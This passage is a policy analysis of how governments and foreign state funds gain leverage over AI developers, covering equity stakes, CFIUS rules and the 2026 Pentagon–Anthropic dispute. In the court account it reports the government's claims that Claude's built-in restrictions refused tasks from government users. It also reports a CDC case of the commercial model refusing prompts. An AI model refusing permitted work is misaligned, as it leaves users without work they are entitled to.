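Past cases support the fear that a government stake would bring political pressure, but they don't show that the government needs shares to apply it. The White House says it used the threat of its golden share in U.S. Steel over the company's Granite City plant. When the US government owned about 61% of General Motors after the 2009 rescue, it said it would stay out of daily management, yet Congress passed a law that gave a right to arbitration to dealers the company had dropped. Congress could have passed the same law for a company the government didn't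 own. Washington also put pressure on Intel and Nvidia when it owned no shares in either. A stake in an AI developer would add to the leverage Washington already has as a customer and regulator.

Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned against nationalization and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax". His warning applies more to a 50% stake than to a 5% one. But later officials could use even a small stake for purposes its negotiators didn't intend. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives were already considering how to use the existing stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election.

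### How much would safeguards help?

Non-voting shares would prevent the government from choosing directors or backing a hostile bid. They would not stop officials from wanting the share price to rise or from threatening a company with the loss of a contract. They would also deny the public the say that Sanders wants it to have, so they suit OpenAI's offer but defeat the purpose of his bill.

An arm's-length fund could separate the people who vote the shares from the people who buy AI services or write safety rules. Sanders's commission would partly achieve this separation. Commissioners couldn't own AI shares, have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving. But the commission would be inside the Treasury, its members would be political appointees, and it would have to pursue five goals that often conflict. A fund whose only duty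 was to earn returns would be easier to keep independent, but it would have no mandate to hold back a dangerous model.

If every leading developer gave the government a 5% stake, as Altman suggested, the government would have much less reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. It would still have a reason to prefer companies in its fund to start-ups outside it, and to be lenient with the whole industry. Both reasons would be weaker if the fund also held shares in thousands of companies outside AI. Anthropic's tax-funded dividend would come close to that result without the government owning any shares, since it would collect from competitors on equal terms.

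Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt and should accompany any stake. Sanders's commission would publish its votes every quarter and report each year on the main positions it had taken in boardrooms, except where that would reveal confidential company information. No such rule covers the government's current holdings. Even this rule would not cover calls from the White House to chief executives, which officials seem to have used to apply much of the pressure described so far. A rule requiring agencies to log their contacts with companies they partly own would reveal more of this pressure if it also covered the president's staff.

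## What rights may foreign state funds hold in AI and compute firms?

Foreign governments bought stakes in AI developers while the US government was still debating whether to do so. By June 2026, Abu Dhabi's MGX owned stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Foreign funds have little formal control over these developers because insiders hold most of the votes and a foreign investor that asks for a board seat can trigger a US security review.

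### Who owns what?

The main foreign state investors come from the Gulf and Singapore. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has invested in Anthropic and xAI. HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, has invested in xAI. Singapore's two funds are GIC, which manages the country's foreign reserves, and Temasek, a state-owned holding company.

| Fund | AI developers | Chips and data centres |
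|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, amounts undisclosed | Partner in Stargate; one of the buyers of Aligned |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Almost $500 million of Anthropic shares, bought from FTX | About four-fifths of GlobalFoundries in 2025; co-led a $1.38 billion round for Crusoe |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic and xAI, amounts undisclosed | A data-centre venture with Blue Owl, worth over $3 billion |
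| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | $3 billion in xAI | Its own data centres at home |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic, amount undisclosed | None covered here |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic, amount undisclosed | Backs the group that agreed to buy Aligned |

The funds' shares of the developers are probably small. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, so the round's investors together got 6.7% of the company (Anthropic, 2026). Cloud companies supplied $15 billion of the money. GIC co-led the round, and MGX and Temasek were among 18 "significant investors". If the 28 named investors other than the cloud companies and memory-chip makers had split the remaining $50 billion equally, each would have received less than 0.2% of the company.

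No fund has publicly disclosed a right to a board seat, a board observer or technical data at any of the three developers. The funds also have little influence through their votes because, as described earlier, founders, trustees or a foundation choose the directors at all three. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), GIC could not elect a director on its own even if it bought every share offered to the public.

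Private companies often promise their larger investors regular financial statements, and the state funds may have that right too. This right usually ends when a company lists its shares, because it must then publish its accounts.

State funds have much more control further down the supply chain. In October 2025, an investor group including MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy all of Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. The buyers will choose Aligned's board, but they have not published how they divide that power. Aligned is a landlord, so its board can decide where to build and which cloud companies get the space, but not which models run there.

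Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, has enough votes at the American chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries to elect the board without anyone else's support. The US Commerce Department plans to take a minority stake, which would give it less power over the company than Mubadala has. GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips in 2018, so Mubadala's control does not extend to frontier compute.

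### When can Washington review a foreign stake?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. There is no minimum ownership percentage. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) defines control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the investor uses it. That power can come from votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or other means. Important matters include leasing principal assets, closing facilities, approving the budget and signing significant contracts.

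In the regulation's examples, a foreign company that buys 9% of an American business and gets a veto over dismissing its senior executives has control. A company that buys 13% and appoints one of seven directors does not have control, as long as its other rights are ordinary protections for small shareholders, such as the right to block a sale of the entire business and to buy new shares to avoid dilution. Even a 20% holder can avoid control by signing an irrevocable promise to stay passive.

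By this definition, a foreign fund that held the defence department's golden share in Tarn Compute would almost certainly control Tarn, because it could block the company's largest leases.

In 2018, Congress also let CFIUS review smaller stakes in companies that handle sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data. The regulations call them TID US businesses. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* reproduces the test. A non-controlling stake is a "covered investment" if it gives the foreign investor any one of these:

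- access to material technical information that is not public;
- a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate a director;
- a part in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares.

This test differs from the idea of control in earlier sections because it makes an exception for voting. A fund can vote 8% of a chip designer's shares without making a covered investment, but if it sends a non-voting observer to board meetings, CFIUS can review the deal. The rule is sensible if it aims to protect technical knowledge as well as control, since board papers may describe a chip years before it is on sale.

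Companies that design advanced AI chips generally qualify as TID businesses because their products need export licences. Data-centre operators are less certain to qualify, because renting out Nvidia's chips is not the same as designing or making them. The regulations' infrastructure list includes data centres at the landing points of undersea cables, but not data centres in general. A foreign observer at a company like Tarn might therefore fall outside the test unless Tarn also developed controlled technology or held enough sensitive data about Americans. This is a significant gap if, as Yi and colleagues argue, the operator is usually the company that matters most for chips already in place.

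### When must an investor file?

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires foreign investors to file in two situations. In one, the investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID business and a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets the threshold at 25% of the votes in the business and 49% of the votes in the investor. A state can't easily get under the 49% limit by putting a majority-owned company between itself and the investor, because CFIUS treats a parent as owning all of its subsidiary.

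The investor must also file if the American company makes or develops technology that would need a licence for export to the investor's home country, and the deal gives the investor control or is a covered investment. This rule has no minimum stake and applies to private investors as well as state funds. In either situation, the parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal. The penalty for failing to file can be as high as the value of the investment.

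The rules also exempt a foreign investor from being treated as gaining control if it buys 10% or less of a company's voting interest purely as a passive investment. A small stake is not enough to qualify, since a 2% investor with an observer seat is not passive. There is also no minimum stake for a covered investment.

### An 8% stake with and without an observer

Larch Silicon, an invented company, designs AI chips in Texas. A Gulf wealth fund, wholly owned by its government, wants to buy 8% of Larch's ordinary voting shares. Larch would need a licence to export its chips to the fund's country. The fund asks for no vetoes and no technical data. Only one of the two contract drafts gives it a board observer seat.

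| Test | With an observer seat | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fund control Larch? | No | No |
| Is it a covered investment? | Yes | No |
| Must it file as a foreign government? | No, 8% is below 25% | No |
| Must it file because of the technology? | Yes | No |
| Result | File 30 days before completion | No filing, and probably no CFIUS jurisdiction |

The observer seat alone determines whether the investor has to file. This appears to contradict an example still printed in the filing regulation, in which a foreign company buys 4% and an observer seat without having to file. But the outcome in that example depends on a list of industries that the operative part of the rule no longer uses.

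If Larch's chips could be exported to the fund's country without a licence, CFIUS could still review the deal because of the observer seat, but the fund would not have to file. Certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the covered-investment rule, but investors from the Gulf states and Singapore are not.

If the fund added the observer a year later, the 2018 law would still apply, because it also covers changes in an existing investor's rights, according to a Treasury notice published by GovInfo.

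The Gulf fund could instead become a limited partner in an American venture fund that buys the 8%. Under an example in the regulations, reproduced by eCFR, a foreign limited partner can sit on the venture fund's advisory board without making a covered investment, as long as it takes no part in the portfolio company's decisions and receives none of the company's technical secrets. If the venture fund's manager gave the Gulf fund Larch's chip designs, the Gulf fund would have to file.

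Given these two drafts, Larch's lawyers would probably advise dropping the observer. The company would get the same money at least a month sooner, and the fund would lose its best source of information about Larch's plans.

### What can a review take away?

Investors can file either a short declaration or a full notice with CFIUS, according to the committee's report to Congress for 2025. The committee must answer a declaration within 30 days. A full notice gets a 45-day review and, if necessary, an investigation of up to 45 more days. If the committee sends the case to the president, he has 15 days to decide. Deals that would give a foreign government control normally go to the investigation stage. CFIUS can also review deals that nobody filed.

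Once CFIUS clears an investment, it can't normally reopen the case. It must also keep filings confidential, including the fact that they exist. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether MGX filed before investing in Anthropic or accepted terms that made filing unnecessary.

If the committee is worried about a deal but doesn't want to block it, it can negotiate a national security agreement. Cravath notes that these agreements often require government-approved directors or officers and new security policies. Some require the company to consult the government before closing a plant. At Larch, an agreement might exclude the fund's observer from the parts of meetings that cover chip designs, government customers and export controls.

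Most notices do not lead to such conditions. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, counts 207 notices and 140 declarations in 2025. Investors from the United Arab Emirates submitted 18 of the notices, the third most after China and Japan. CFIUS imposed conditions on 25 notices, or about 12%. In 2023, according to Cravath, about a fifth of distinct notices ended in conditional approval, though the two firms may not have counted in exactly the same way.

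Supervision of existing agreements has also loosened. CFIUS ended 23 agreements in 2025 and signed 15 new ones. It disclosed no fines and made about half as many compliance visits as the year before, although three government shutdowns in 2025 may explain some of the drop. A fund that agreed to stay away from technical data therefore faces less checking than before.

### How Cerebras, Rain AI and FTX's shares turned out

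Cerebras, a Californian company that makes unusually large AI chips, still had to wait for CFIUS approval after removing an investor's voting rights. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, agreed in 2024 to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares. The companies first notified CFIUS of a sale of voting stock, then switched to non-voting shares and asked to withdraw the notice, arguing that CFIUS had no authority over such shares. The unresolved review helped delay Cerebras's stock market listing. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the sale.

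Non-voting shares make control by an investor less likely, but the investor can still get an observer seat or technical information. CFIUS also had reason to consider G42's business with Cerebras, not just its shares. G42 accounted for 83% of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024, and Cerebras was building a network of supercomputers for it. Even without votes, G42 could have seriously harmed Cerebras by cancelling its orders.

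Prosperity7, the venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round in 2022 for Rain AI, a chip start-up in San Francisco. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7 sell all its shares after a CFIUS review. An American venture firm bought them. Neither CFIUS nor the companies explained why conditions on the investment would not have been enough. Prosperity7's rights at Rain AI are not public, but lead investors often ask for a board seat, which would have made its position more sensitive than G42's later one.

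When FTX's stake in Anthropic was sold in 2024, a state fund bought shares that already had no votes. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had invested in 2021 and later went bankrupt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% and reports that institutional buyers paid $884 million for it. The largest buyer, a Mubadala company, paid almost $500 million. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds around the same time. It may have been more relaxed about Mubadala because the shares were non-voting and the money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. Anthropic also had no reason to expect later funding from the buyer.

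CFIUS's public record cannot be used to test whether these outcomes improved security. The cases do suggest that the committee considers an investor's whole relationship with a company, and that giving up votes does not guarantee quick approval.

### Faster reviews for trusted investors

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries. His policy also welcomed passive foreign investments that give the investor no voting rights, board rights or access to technology. That year the Treasury launched the Known Investor pilot programme, which collects information about investors in advance so that CFIUS doesn't have to ask for it again with every deal.

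The draft rules, published in February 2026, would limit the fast track to investors with at least three CFIUS filings in the previous three years, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*. CFIUS would also consider an investor's record and its ties to adversary countries, and the Treasury's notice in the Federal Register makes distance from foreign adversaries central to the programme. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) explains that eligibility would not formally depend on nationality.

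According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS Known Investor Program*, investors would have to prove that distance by disclosing their partners and business in adversary countries, any subsidies or contracts from foreign governments, and where they buy hardware and software. These disclosures would be uncomfortable for funds that also invest in China, as several Gulf and Singaporean funds do. Pillsbury, an American law firm, expects the program to mainly benefit frequent filers from countries that CFIUS already considers low-risk.

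The filing requirement means the programme would mostly help investors that want more than a financial stake. Funds that regularly ask for observer seats and technical data build a record with CFIUS through their filings, while a fund that always gives up these rights may never need to file. The programme could therefore make such rights easier to ask for.

It is not yet clear how much time the fast-track programme will save, and HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) calls its practical benefits uncertain. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in September that a US official expected the programme to begin in 2027. CFIUS did open a new online portal for investors' filings on 29 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026).

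### How do Britain's rules differ?

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, requires an investor to notify the government before its shares or votes in a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors rise above 25%, 50% or 75%. The investor must also notify if it gains enough votes to pass or block any class of company resolution. A deal completed without approval is legally void.

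The 17 sectors include AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure, but their definitions are narrower than their names suggest. The AI category originally covered work on identifying or tracking people, objects or events, on advanced robotics and on cyber security. A company developing a general chatbot might have found it hard to tell whether the definition covered it.

Ministers can also call in deals for stakes below 25% if the investor would gain "material influence" over a company's policy. They can normally do this for up to five years after completion, provided they act within six months of learning about the deal. The law applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

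Under these rules, the Gulf fund could buy 8% of a British version of Larch and appoint an observer without notifying anyone. Ministers could still call in the deal, but they would need to argue that an 8% stake and an observer seat amounted to material influence. The American rule is much stricter about this investment. The British rules make it clearer to companies when they must file, but less clear whether the government will intervene later.

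That uncertainty lasted almost three years for FTDI, a chip designer based in Glasgow. A holding company with Chinese owners bought 80.2% of it in December 2021, shortly before the Act came into force. Ministers used their power to review earlier deals, and in November 2024 they ordered the holding company to sell its entire stake. They said that FTDI's technology could be used in ways that harmed national security and that its owner could disrupt supplies to critical infrastructure.

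In January 2024 the British government allowed e&, a telecoms group majority-owned by the UAE government, to keep its 14.6% stake in Vodafone and an agreement that gave e&'s chief executive a seat on Vodafone's board. The government required Vodafone to set up a committee to oversee work that affected national security. Although Vodafone is a phone company, the case is probably the best guide to how Britain would treat a large minority stake in a data-centre operator.

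### Does money without votes still buy influence?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the clearest account of this risk in a leaked message to staff on 20 July 2025. Oladimeji (2025) reported in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* that Amodei wanted access to Gulf capital, which he put at $100 billion or more. Two months earlier, Trump had toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE with a group of technology executives, as Powers (2026) recounts in *Nvidia in the Gulf*. Anthropic was not in the group, and its competitors were already raising money in the Gulf.

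Amodei defended taking the money by saying that Anthropic would accept only "purely financial" investments that were narrow in scope and gave investors no leverage over the company. He also thought that refusing the money would put Anthropic at a disadvantage unless the whole industry refused it. He acknowledged that the profits might enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the message as a sign that the company was abandoning its ethics for cash.

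A foreign state fund may influence a company even if it holds no votes. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could give investors "soft power". Because the fund can decline to invest next time, managers who need its money may avoid upsetting it even if no one makes a threat. Amodei also worried that the largest investors might eventually ask for more than a financial return.

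Weeks after the message leaked, Anthropic accepted money from QIA in a $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described this as an opening to a source of capital Anthropic had previously ignored. GIC led a $30 billion round in February 2026, and MGX invested in a third round in May. Anthropic raised $108 billion in these three rounds within nine months.

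This is good evidence that the need for capital changed Anthropic's policy on who could invest, but not that the investors changed anything else. There seems to be no public case of a Gulf or Singaporean fund getting one of the three developers to release a model, drop a safety rule or move a computing cluster. As with In-Q-Tel, though, any such influence could have been private.

The funds' soft power depends on how badly a developer needs its next funding round and how easily it could replace them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. But these bills fall due over several years, and Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the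 first half of 2026. Its May round also had 25 named investors besides the three state funds, not counting its suppliers.

A stock market listing should weaken the funds' bargaining power further, because a listed company can sell shares to almost anyone. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. Amodei's worry is therefore less serious now than in 2025, when Anthropic was smaller and had fewer ways to raise $10 billion. It would become serious again if share prices fell sharply and only state funds were still willing to buy.

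The funds also need access to American investments. QIA plans to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years, nearly as much as its current assets, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). A fund with that much at stake would be unwise to press an American developer for technical secrets and risk being caught by CFIUS.

MGX is the hardest investor to regard as purely financial. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and also chairs G42, which is building a campus in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI plans to run part of its computing. MGX's shares in OpenAI would give it no right to object if OpenAI pulled out of the campus. But pulling out would disappoint MGX, G42 and the UAE government, all of which Sheikh Tahnoon represents.

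## How much control does a government gain as a customer?

In February 2026 the Pentagon was a customer of Anthropic, with an agreement worth up to $200 million, but it owned no shares in the company and had no seat on its board. It used its position as a customer to demand that Anthropic drop its last restrictions on military use of its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the administration tried to stop every company that works for the US military from doing any business with Anthropic. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a security risk.

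### The contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025, Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through partner companies' platforms. The $200 million agreement followed in July and was to run for two years.

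Military users had looser rules than the public. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. But Anthropic always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through its contracts. Once a copy of Claude Gov is running on a classified system, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. If the Pentagon had ignored the limits, Anthropic might never have found out. But the Pentagon's platform partners had also agreed to the limits, so ignoring them would have put those partners in breach.

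In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon argued that officials should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

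### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

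The two threats contradict each other, because the DPA threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger. Together they still made some sense as a bargaining tactic. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the DPA threat meant the company might be forced to keep supplying the Pentagon anyway.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude.

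The private talks were friendlier. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and Hegseth did not carry out the DPA threat.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had usually reserved the supply-chain risk label for companies it suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). It applied the label to Anthropic under two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The table draws on Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

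| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
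| Outcome | Lin ruled the designation unlawful | The court upheld it by two votes to one |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued an injunction that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation, but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier. She had no authority over the second designation, and the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it, so Anthropic remained barred from Pentagon work despite its win in California. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

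The final rulings also split. On 27 August, Lin gave judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about two weeks later, in an onstage interview at a defence industry conference, Michael said the company was still a supply-chain risk because of the second case. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation.

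Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, and no settlement has become public.

### The case for the designation

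Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion for the D.C. Circuit relied heavily on Anthropic's description of its product. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, and Amodei has written that this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". A commander can't be sure how such a model will respond to an unusual order in combat. Justice Department lawyers told Lin's court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026).

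The government could also point to more than one occasion when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and to a dispute during an overseas military operation over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude there. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt that the model would perform as needed.

The wording of the second law helps the government because it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use, so the supplier need not be a foreign enemy. If "manipulate" doesn't require bad intent, a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests could fit the definition.

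Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's argument on free speech, which is a good one based on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. Hegseth acted only when the company refused a contract term. In Katsas's view, the First Amendment does not require the Pentagon to keep a supplier whose terms it considers dangerous.

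### The case against it

Anthropic openly refused to sign a clause, which is very different from secretly tampering with a product. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also run security tests on each new model before anyone uses it on a mission.

The incidents the government cited look weaker in Lin's account. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute about the overseas operation came from a remark an Anthropic executive made to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

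By the summer, the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly train its moral views into a model before delivery. That risk is hard to disprove, but the government kept using Claude for months, kept negotiating, and soon sought access to Anthropic's next model. Lin thought this did not fit with a real fear of sabotage.

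The Pentagon also had the obvious milder option of no longer buying Claude. Both laws require the Pentagon to find that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, and Lin saw nothing in the record about which ones it had considered. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* likewise contrasts the rarely used statute with the ordinary procurement channels the Pentagon could have used.

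Lin's best evidence on free speech was a memo in which Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. If the dispute had been only about a contract term, the company's press statements should not have mattered.

The evidence on motive supports both judges. The refusal clearly started the confrontation, but the memo and the angry public posts suggest that officials also wanted to punish a critic. Anthropic has the better argument on what the law means. Nearly every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning would let a defence secretary designate almost any of them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the action. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary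 when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that other contractors can no longer be sure what might get them designated.

### Why the label threatened more than the contract was worth

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. The company raised $30 billion from investors in the same month as the ultimatum, so it could easily have survived losing the Pentagon's business.

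The designation and the wider ban were a much larger threat. Anthropic told Lin's court that, if they took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly maximum. These are a litigant's own forecasts, and they went untested because Lin's injunction kept the full ban from taking effect.

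Most of the claimed loss would come from other companies' reactions. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and applied the ban to all defence contracts. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

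Hegseth's announcement could also have threatened Anthropic's access to compute. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing capacity and also sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, his ban on "any commercial activity" would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the military. A developer that lost its main cloud suppliers could not train its next model or serve most of its users. None of the shareholdings described so far would let a government cut a developer off from those suppliers.

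Lin ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority for this secondary boycott. The D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower restriction, under which the Pentagon can refuse to buy from Anthropic and can stop its contractors from using Anthropic for Pentagon work. A cloud company may therefore sell computing time to both Anthropic and the Pentagon, as long as it keeps Claude out of what it supplies to the Pentagon.

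Contractors may go further than the law requires, which gives the government extra influence that it doesn't have to defend in court. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a contractor with a few Claude subscriptions, cancelling them may be cheaper than proving that nobody used Claude on a military project.

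Investors seem to have worried less. Some questioned Anthropic about the ban in March, but the company raised another $65 billion in May while the second designation was in force. Investors may have expected Anthropic to win in court, or decided that the rest of its business was growing fast enough to make up for the loss.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". In a March statement from Anthropic, he later apologised for the message's tone and noted that even OpenAI had called the deal confusing.

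If that description is right, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to limit military use in different ways. Anthropic wanted a promise in the contract that it had no technical means of enforcing, while OpenAI relied at least partly on technical safeguards. Katsas's reasoning seems to fit OpenAI's approach better, because a working safety layer can stop a military user in the middle of a task, but the Pentagon evidently saw less danger in a limit it had agreed to.

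Less is known about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so both companies have probably accepted some version of it. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

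The Pentagon never got the clause it wanted from Anthropic, but it did get it from other companies. It could do so because several companies could offer models of similar quality. If only one developer had been able to do the job, a threat to buy elsewhere would have had little force.

### The ordinary levers

Most of a customer's control comes from routine decisions. Contract terms are the most direct means of control, but an agency has to know what it wants from them. In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to help its contracting officers negotiate rights in AI systems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that the dispute with Anthropic began within five months of the guide's publication and argues that the dispute exposed a conflicted strategy.

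A government can control which companies compete for its work by granting or withholding clearances and accreditation. Besides its facility clearance, Anthropic needed approval in June 2025 before agencies could use Claude with their most sensitive unclassified data. Vetting can take well over a year, so a government can shut out a new supplier by delaying it. However, these requirements apply only to government work, and a developer without any clearance can still train whatever model it likes.

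An agency that wants guaranteed computing time has to reserve and pay for it. At the Lambda price quoted earlier, the $100 million a year that the Pentagon could have paid Anthropic would rent about 4,600 H100 chips. That is enough to be useful for running models, but far fewer chips than a frontier cluster has. A reservation would give the Pentagon a contractual claim to those chips but no say over the rest of the cluster.

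Early access to new models depends mostly on goodwill. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it released Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, outside the company in April 2026. It later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA soon began using the model. Anthropic was suing the government at the time. Officials probably learned more about the model from these briefings than a board observer would have, but they had no contractual right to that information.

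### Could the Pentagon manage without Claude?

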